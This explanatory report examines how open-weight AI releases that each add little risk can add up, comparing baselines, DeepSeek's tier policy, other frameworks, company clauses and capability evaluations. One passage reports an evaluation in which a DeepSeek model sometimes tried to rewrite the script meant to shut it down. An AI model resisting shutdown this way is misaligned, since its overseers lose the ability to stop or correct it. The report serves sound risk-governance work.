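# Attributing Cumulative Risk Across a Sequence of Open-Weight AI Releases

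## Why releases that each add little can add up to a large risk

An open-weight model is an AI model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what output the model gives for an input, and a person who has them needs nothing more from the developer. Developers considering such a release, and governments considering restricting one, usually ask how much danger the new model adds to what people can already do. Cumulative risk is the total danger added by a series of releases. It can be large even if each release added little, and attributing it means working out how much of the total each release accounts for.

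Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Open weights let universities, small firms and speakers of minority languages build on models they couldn't afford to train, but they also let people remove a model's safeguards. A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for repeated attempts at misuse. A user who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Most people lack the skill to do this, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that they don't need it, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

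Open release is also irreversible. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, but copies survive on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) observed that Llama 3.1, then a state-of-the-art open model with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it or switch it off, which lowers the risk again. An open model remains available, so it is still there when every later developer decides whether to release another.

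### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds relative to a stated baseline, such as existing models, the technology of 2023, or a world without open releases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the standard way to think about open models with the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that studies of misuse often showed what people could do with a model, but not that they couldn't do it otherwise. For instance, an open language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet.

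The framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also ran two trial analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers have long had such tools and defenders gain from new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a model tuned to a particular person lets non-experts do what used to take skill with Photoshop.

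The approach spread quickly. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024) applied it in a report on open weights and found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule them out for the future. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus in favour of the approach, which they explained on the grounds that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk that openness adds.

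Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contrast it with absolute risk, the total amount. Absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data. Even without a credible probability of catastrophe, researchers can compare two models, or people working with and without a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says the increase in risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, not a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

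Kapoor and colleagues' framework leaves the choice of baseline open. Its second and third steps cover risk and defences in the absence of open models, so an assessor who followed them literally would compare every release with a world that has none. But Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other reference points, including hypothetical ones, and warned that the framework is not a complete procedure for deciding on releases. This becomes a problem when developers use the latest available models as the baseline, because each release then changes the baseline for the next.

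### Four releases under a limit of 4

In an invented example, four developers release models A, B, C and D, in that order. Risk is measured in arbitrary units above a no-open-release world, a hypothetical present in which no developer had published the weights of models in the series. Model A has a risk of 3, B of 6, C of 9 and D of 12. Assuming that a person intent on harm will choose the most dangerous model available, the total risk equals that model's risk.

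Suppose no release may add more than 4 to the risk that exists just before it. A, B, C and D are released in turn and each adds 3, so all four pass, and the total reaches 12, three times the limit. If D had been released first, it would have added 12 and failed, so the same model can pass or fail depending on what was released before it.

The general point takes one line of algebra. Write R₀ for the risk before the first release and Rₙ for the risk after the nth. The increments then cancel in the middle:

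(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If a rule limits each bracket to L, the sum can still reach n × L. With L at 4, four releases could add 16 and ten could add 40. The rule sets no limit on the total because it doesn't limit n.

A limit of zero on the risk each release may add would stop the total from rising. Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The AI companies whose policies they reviewed refer instead to increases that are small or not meaningful, and small increases can add up over many releases.

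The assumption that the worst model sets the total is a simplification that probably underestimates the risk. It implies that another model at 12 would add nothing. Williams and colleagues examine a similar case, in which a company relaxes its safeguards to match those of a rival's equally capable model. They find that misuse risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They rate the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The assumption fits accidents even less well, because the harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

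### Three baselines for the same release

The choice of baseline changes the answer for D. Suppose total risk is 20 with all four models available, but would be 8 in a world with no open releases and 4 with 2023 technology.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Increase to 20 | What the increase covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world just before D, with A, B and C available | 17 | 3 | D alone |
| No open releases | 8 | 12 | The series A to D |
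| 2023 technology | 4 | 16 | The series, plus everything else that changed after 2023 |

All three increases are correct, but each is measured against a different baseline. A developer who reports "a marginal risk of 3" without naming the baseline leaves out most of the information needed to interpret the number. The gap of 4 between the last two rows has nothing to do with open weights and might come from closed models or from technology outside AI. A developer who accepts the 2023 baseline still takes responsibility for that gap.

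Against the limit of 4, D passes on the first baseline and fails on the other two. If the no-open-release world had been the baseline from the start, A would have passed at 3 and B would have failed at 6, so the sequence would have ended after one release. Under the stricter 2023 baseline, even A would fail, because on its own it would bring risk in today's world to 11, which is 7 above the 2023 level. However, a release can fail against a fixed baseline even when it adds no risk. If a fifth developer now released a model no more dangerous than A, it would change nothing, because D is already available, yet it would fail the 2023 test. Avoiding such verdicts is a large part of the appeal of comparing a release with what already exists.

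### How researchers came to state the problem

Doubts about the baseline predate the argument about accumulation. In June 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised the question of whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. It also considered including systems that competitors will probably release, but warned that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

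In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that even if each advance in capability raises marginal risk only slightly, "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk indefinitely" could produce a substantial increase and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. They compared this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating. They proposed that companies or regulators set a stable threshold of tolerable risk before judging marginal risk against it.

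In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made the argument more bluntly. It rejects comparison with earlier open-weight releases outright, as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", and warns of exponential growth in risk. Risk does accumulate across releases, but whether it grows exponentially depends on how the limit is set. If each release can add a fixed amount, risk grows linearly, so ten releases that each add 3 take the example from 8 to 38. If the limit is a percentage of existing risk, growth can be exponential. Ten releases that each add 25% would take the example from 8 to about 75.

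The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, named this pattern "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The term means growth in total risk through steps that each pass a test of marginal risk. The Forum also noted that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. In the example, if the developer of B had ignored the rule and released a model at 12, later developers could have gone to 16 while complying with it. The Forum did not recommend fixing the baseline at some past date, and left the matter open. A fixed baseline is consistent and clear, but it could handicap careful developers while others carry on, and it does not account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI.

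Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the example, the first gives 16 and the second gives 3 for the same moment. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They worry about a drift toward post-AI baselines, under which each model looks incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to name their baseline, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The last request is hard to meet with open weights, because nobody can take back A, B or C.

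In October 2025, Williams and colleagues distinguished the boiling frog from a faster process they call a race to the bottom. In the race, one defector sets a low standard and others drop to it at once to stay competitive. The boiling frog requires no defector. Each company can reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, and the total risk may grow unnoticed if no regulator or other body is watching it. The running example fits this second pattern, since nobody in it breaks a rule.

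The *International AI Safety Report 2026* retains the warning and applies it to successive open-weight releases. It states that incremental increases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk" even when each one appears acceptable, and one of its two citations for this is to Alaga and Chen. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues repeated the point and advised developers to review periodically whether cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights. Z.AI has thus accepted that cumulative risk should be reviewed, even though its own models would count toward the total.

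The case that small risks accumulate rests far more on arithmetic than on measurement, so agreement on the mechanism doesn't show how large the effect is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains part of the difficulty, which is that absolute risk can rise undetected across the whole field when baselines shift and differ between companies.

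### Better defences can hold the total down

In the same passage as their warning, Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues had already included this idea in the fifth step of their framework.

In the example, suppose that before D is released, defenders improve enough to cut the risk from any open model by a third. C now contributes 6 instead of 9, and D will contribute 8 instead of 12. If the other 8 units of risk stay the same, the total falls from 17 to 14 when defenses improve, then rises to 16 when D, the more dangerous model, is released. An assessor who compared only the first and last totals would credit D with lowering risk by 1, but D raised it by 2 and the better defenses lowered it by 3.

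Risk can accumulate across releases, but it doesn't always. Whether the total rises or falls depends on whether attackers or defenders improve faster, and open weights help both. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders build local tools and respond faster, and that whether a model's risk is tolerable therefore depends on the society that receives it. There is little evidence that defenders are keeping up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content remain at an early stage. One study cited in the report suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

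## Checking whether a release rule lets risk build up

Four questions are usually enough to tell whether a rule for releasing models allows risk creep:

1. What does the rule compare a new model with?
2. Does that baseline move when other developers release models?
3. Is there also a fixed ceiling, and does it apply to every release?
4. Does anyone review the total, with the power to stop the next release?

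An evaluator can answer the second question by applying the rule again to the same candidate model, supposing that a rival has just released a stronger one. If the verdict can change, the baseline moves. The limit of 4 in the running example has a moving baseline, since D passes only after C is released.

A moving baseline does little harm if the rule also sets a fixed ceiling on total risk. With a ceiling of 10, A, B and C pass and D fails, even though D adds only 3. The ceiling has to cover every release, because a single exempt model can take the total past it. A review also has to come before the next release. A review after D can affect only the decision on a fifth model, since nobody can recall D.

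### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which sets conditions for releasing weights. By 4 December the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies that social media users had saved. The report gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), which appeared a day later, describes the policy as published and doesn't mention a withdrawal. DeepSeek may be revising the text or may have dropped it, so it is safer to treat the policy as a published design than as a rule in force.

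DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns each candidate model a separate tier in each area. A model with mediocre average scores could still be among the most dangerous at hacking, for example. The tier depends on how the candidate compares with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of frontier reference models. ChinaTechNews describes these reference models as the leading closed models available through an API (a paid connection to a model on the developer's servers).

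The table applies the tiers to the running example. It treats the risk levels as capability scores in one area and puts the best closed model at 15.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Required before releasing weights | Scores while C (9) is the strongest open model | Scores once D (12) is out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment | Below 9 | Below 12 |
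| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails, committee approval | From 9 to just under 15 | From 12 to just under 15 |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, committee approval | 15 and above | 15 and above |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three conditions for L2 on top of the red-line analysis. DeepSeek must apply its mitigations strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. It also needs explicit approval from its AI ethics committee, whose seven or more members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that L3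 weights also need the committee's approval, and that the committee can invite outside experts.

Guardrails here are the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, which people who download the weights don't get. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews gives the rate as 12% with guardrails and 40% without. An assessor who tested only the hosted service would have badly underestimated how often the openly released model does this.

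The red-line analysis assesses how close a model comes to an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. 观察者网 traces the red lines to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each of the five red lines describes a risk by the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For a chemical weapon, an analyst would ask what oversight exists where people run the model, who might misuse it, and whether the model supplies a step they could not manage alone. The safety margin for L3 is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after mitigation.

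If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing a capability lowers the model's own score. A paused model keeps its score but can drop a tier during the pause.

Suppose DeepSeek has a model at 11 and the strongest open model is C, at 9. DeepSeek's model is L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Another developer then releases D, at 12. DeepSeek's model is now L1, and DeepSeek can release it after the ordinary assessment, although the model itself hasn't changed. The boundary between L2 and L3 moves in the same way when closed models improve. A model at 15 is L3 today but would be L2 if the best closed model reached 18.

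The drop to L1 is less alarming than it looks. If the most dangerous available model determines the total risk, a model at 11 adds nothing when one at 12 is already available. L1 therefore in effect allows no added risk, and the total can rise only through releases in L2 and L3, where the red lines apply.

This defence of L1 depends on the assumption about the most dangerous model, and that assumption is weakest for two of DeepSeek's risk areas, cyberattacks and loss of control. In cyberattacks, a DeepSeek model at 11 might reach criminals who would never have found D. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a disaster, two could double that chance. If we also assume the chances are independent, ten such models would carry a combined chance of about 9.6%. Nine of them could be L1 in DeepSeek's scheme because each was slightly less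 capable than the tenth.

### How far the red lines correct the moving baseline

The red lines are the closest thing in DeepSeek's policy to a fixed ceiling. If one were set at 13 in the running example, D would pass at 12 and a fifth model at 15 would fail. The limit of 4 on added risk would allow the fifth model, because it adds only 3 to what D already makes possible. As long as every developer follows DeepSeek's rule, each model that raises the maximum is checked against the red line, so the total stays below 13.

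The protection weakens if one developer does not follow the rule. Suppose a company without red lines releases a model at 16, and DeepSeek has a candidate at 14. The candidate is weaker than both the best open model and the best closed one, so it falls into L1 and avoids the formal red-line analysis, even though it is above the line. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable could still stop the release. A simpler safeguard would be to require a red-line analysis for any model near a red line, whatever its tier. The policy would still treat weak models lightly, but another company's reckless release would no longer let a model above the line skip the analysis.

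A red line for each model limits the total risk only if later models don't add to it. Suppose three developers each release a model with a risk of 12, and the second and third models each add 2 to the total because they reach new users. Each model is below a red line of 13, but the total risk is 16. In such cases, a rule needs a limit for the whole series as well as one for each model.

DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. 程 reports that each risk estimate must record severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. The last item deals directly with accumulation, and the 2025 clauses of the six Western companies discussed below contain no comparable requirement. But the policy, as 程 describes it, sets no maximum for the cumulative contribution. It also names no baseline, so D's entry could be 3 or 12.

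Outsiders would also struggle to check the result. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The margin could shrink from 4 to 3 to 1 over three releases without outsiders noticing. DeepSeek does plan to publish a model card with each release, summarising the test results and the reasons for the decision, and it requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. But the ethics committee that approves the releases is part of the company, and its remit does not cover the combined risk from all developers' releases.

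### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 uses the same red lines as DeepSeek, but it uses a different comparison to determine how closely to examine a model. Tse and colleagues compare the model with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them calls for standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

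This baseline moves whenever a closed model improves, but a rival's open-weight release moves it only if that model becomes the frontier. Suppose the best open model scores 12 and the best closed model scores 15, and a year later they score 17 and 20. The gap is still 3, so the framework would suggest the same scrutiny, although the open model is now 5 points more capable. If closed models improved faster than open ones, an open model could even get lighter scrutiny while becoming more dangerous.

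Closed models are also a doubtful baseline for misuse, because their developers can refuse requests and ban users. If those controls work, a dangerous ability in a closed model is not really available to a criminal, and the comparison understates the risk added by an open model with the same ability. Tse and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the framework, where they argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should measure the most a well-resourced group could extract from it by fine-tuning. It would make sense to apply this reasoning to the levels of scrutiny as well as the thresholds.

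The thresholds come closer to a ceiling. The framework places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green allows full release. Yellow calls for a restricted or staged release, such as giving access to approved researchers or offering a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. Red suspends the release. Z.AI staged the release of its own GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are published, the model counts towards cumulative risk like any other.

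The threshold varies with a society's resilience, so the ceiling isn't entirely fixed. The same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is sensible for judging risk but complicates setting a ceiling for open weights, which cross borders freely. A threshold set for the more resilient country would leave the less resilient one exposed.

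On the fourth question, the framework does better than most rules because it includes a periodic review of cumulative trends. It doesn't specify how often developers should carry one out, who should check their work, or what finding should stop a release. A review could also raise the capability threshold. Tse and colleagues say that shared safety work by the open-source community may justify higher thresholds over time. Total risk need not grow if developers raise the threshold because defences have improved, but the review itself becomes a source of risk creep if they raise it because powerful open models have become normal.

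The framework's list of events that should trigger new tests has a related gap. It includes changes to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release of the developer's own model, but not another company's release, which can suddenly change both the baseline and the total.

The framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Comparing two ways of releasing the same model doesn't show how much risk a tenth capable model adds to the first nine, which is needed to calculate a cumulative total.

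### Company clauses on marginal risk

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and found that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the clauses that they and the Frontier Model Forum quoted, and gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Baseline | What another developer's model can change | Conditions |
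|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The world of 2023 for the first assessment, a rival's model for safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, acknowledgement of overall risk, a push for US regulation |
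| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well it protects its weights from theft | Capabilities not meaningfully different from those models' |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Whether a model counts as a critical risk | The harm would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | One factor in a broader assessment |
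| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools such as internet search | Whether a model crosses a danger threshold | The added help must be "material" |

The commitments in the table date from 2025. Companies often rewrite such clauses, so an auditor should look up the version in force on the day of a release. In February 2025, for example, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it removed the line in September. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which may have replaced the text in the table.

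The clauses affect the total risk in two ways. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a model classified as dangerous keeps that classification when a rival releases something similar, and only the safeguards can change. Both companies promised some public acknowledgement if they relaxed them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider similar releases when deciding whether a model counts as dangerous. If a rival's release keeps a model below the threshold, the company has no exception to announce, so risk can build up with less public record.

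Meta's clause is the most permissive as written. It applied to a "critical" model, defined as one without which a threat scenario would not occur. Once D is available, a second model at 12 could not be critical for any threat scenario D already makes possible. If two companies released models at 12 on the same day, each could say that the harm would have happened without its model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

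Microsoft's baseline most clearly moves with open releases, because its clause names current open-weight models as part of the baseline. Amazon's is harder to classify because "existing tools" is ambiguous. The baseline moves slowly if the term means search engines and published research, but it moves with every release if the term includes other AI models, which Williams and colleagues consider possible.

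Anthropic combined a fixed baseline with a moving one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it assessed a model's risk before safeguards relative to the world of 2023, so rivals' releases could not lower the assessed risk, but they could lead Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. The October 2024 clause that allowed this was a large change from Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, which permitted looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government.

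OpenAI attached the most conditions. It promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this matters little when the other model has open weights. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a hosted service is stronger. The condition that overall risk must not rise "meaningfully" is more restrictive, but it applies to one adjustment at a time, so risk can still build up over several adjustments.

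All these clauses also depend on measuring someone else's model correctly, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Open weights make measurement easier, because anyone can download and test them, but assessors can still make errors that affect the total. A limit of zero prevents accumulation only if nobody overestimates the baseline. Suppose an assessor scores D at 12 when its true level is 10. DeepSeek's model at 11 then passes as L1 and appears to add nothing, but it actually raises the maximum by 1.

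The Frontier Model Forum suggested a compromise in which developers would keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information for others to do the same. This would prevent a careful company from falling below its peers, but the norm could still weaken after a reckless release. None of the six clauses limits the total risk across companies or names anyone to review it. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press for regulation comes closest, but it leaves the US government to set the limit.

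### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats the security of weights differently from the safety of models. Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment, on security, as allowing a company to compare its model with open ones. The reasoning is that there is little point in guarding a model against theft if anyone can download a better one. In the running example, a closed model at 11 would need full protection while C is the strongest open model, but might not once D is released. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company could also use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

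For safety, the Code lets a developer do less work on a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that is no more dangerous than a reference model whose risks are acceptable and whose properties the developer knows well enough to compare. This is close to a limit of zero on added risk, so a chain of such comparisons should not raise the total by much. The total can still rise if a more dangerous model goes through the full assessment and the developer judges its risks acceptable, because that model can then become the reference for later ones. The ceiling is therefore the developer's own definition of acceptable risk. The reference can't drift past that definition if it stays fixed, but it can keep rising if the developer defines acceptable risk by what competitors have already released.

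California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, passes on the second question, where most company clauses fail. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to an earlier open-weight model. If D gives toxin-making instructions that no textbook contains, the developer of a fifth model can't use D to argue that its own instructions add nothing.

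It covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. The baseline could also move indirectly, because people post what models write, and a web page with instructions from D might count as a source other than a foundation model. SB 53 also doesn't cap the total risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so a company could still compare its models with its rivals' in its framework.

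## Building a record of releases and their dangerous capabilities

The increases from A, B, C and D add up to the total only if C's increase and D's increase are calculated from the same score for C. If C's developer scores it at 9 and D's developer scores it at 7, the two scores don't cancel and the sum is wrong. Real assessments often have this problem because a developer usually tests a model to decide whether to release it, and chooses the tests, how much effort to put in and which rival models to compare it with for that purpose. An evaluator who wants the total has to turn these separate assessments into one record.

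### What an entry needs

The record first needs a rule for what counts as one release. OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling alongside Inkling-Small, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro exists in versions numbered 0424 and 0813. A workable rule is to treat everything a developer publishes together as one release, score it by its most dangerous model, and open a new entry for each later version. Copies that other people modify belong under the original, because its score should already cover what such changes can make it do. If someone elicits more dangerous capability from C than its assessors did, the record's maintainers should raise C's score. Raising it from 9 to 10 would reduce the amount D adds from 3 to 2 and leave the total at 12.

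The date recorded for each release should be the day the weights become public, which can be well after the launch. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. If another developer had released the weights of an equally capable model during those two weeks, that model would have raised the open maximum and GLM-5.3 would have added little. The launch date is also worth recording because hosted access carries some risk of its own.

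Biology and cyber need separate scores because models don't advance evenly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the June 2026 model with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a model from December 2025, but its cyber ability was similar to that of one from February 2026, a more dangerous result that an average would have hidden.

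Assessors should also give every model the same tests with the same effort, including the same number of attempts, computing budget, tools and assumed adversary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave the adversary vague, which makes their results hard to compare. It proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

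Finally, the score should measure worst-case capability, the most dangerous performance a capable adversary could get from a model by modifying it. A model that refuses every harmful question can score zero on a test it is capable of passing. Mixing worst-case scores with scores for models as shipped distorts the total. Suppose the worst-case levels of A to D are 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the true total is 12, and each model scores 2 lower as shipped. If every developer compares its own model's worst case with its predecessor as shipped, the four report increases of 3, 5, 5 and 5, which sum to 18. If each instead compares its own model as shipped with its predecessor's worst case, they report increases of 1 each, which sum to 4.

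### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt at a worst-case measurement in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. One round of further training made the model stop refusing requests, and other rounds aimed to improve its skills in biology and hacking.

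They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The table gives the biology results for gpt-oss after the further training.

| Biology test | What it measures | Against open models | Against o3 |
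|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | Comparable to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in 52 unpublished procedures | Significantly better | Worse |
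| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Pathogen knowledge, molecular biology and virology | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on average | Similar on average |

The Gryphon test shows why a model's behaviour as released is a poor guide to its capabilities. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

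In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble using tools. Developers work on those weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons, so the low cyber scores may not hold for later models.

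Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues also recommended considering absolute risk to guard against risk creep.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with open rivals was uneven, because they did not give those models the same further training. This probably made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, so the error favored caution in the decision on gpt-oss. It matters more for a cumulative record, because it also understates how dangerous open models already were. The baseline also changed during the study, as Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

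### Entries from 2026

By the summer of 2026, open models could do things in cybersecurity that gpt-oss could not. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

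Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went further a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. This is the most severe outcome, because it lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

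Inkling differs from the other entries because its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, didn't present it as an advance on the frontier. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published on 31 July 2026, describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study of worst-case capability, and testing by four outside organisations. FAR.AI examined weapons and cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The internal results were in line with those of other open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

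In addition to that result, Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A record that keeps only the highest capability score would omit such effects.

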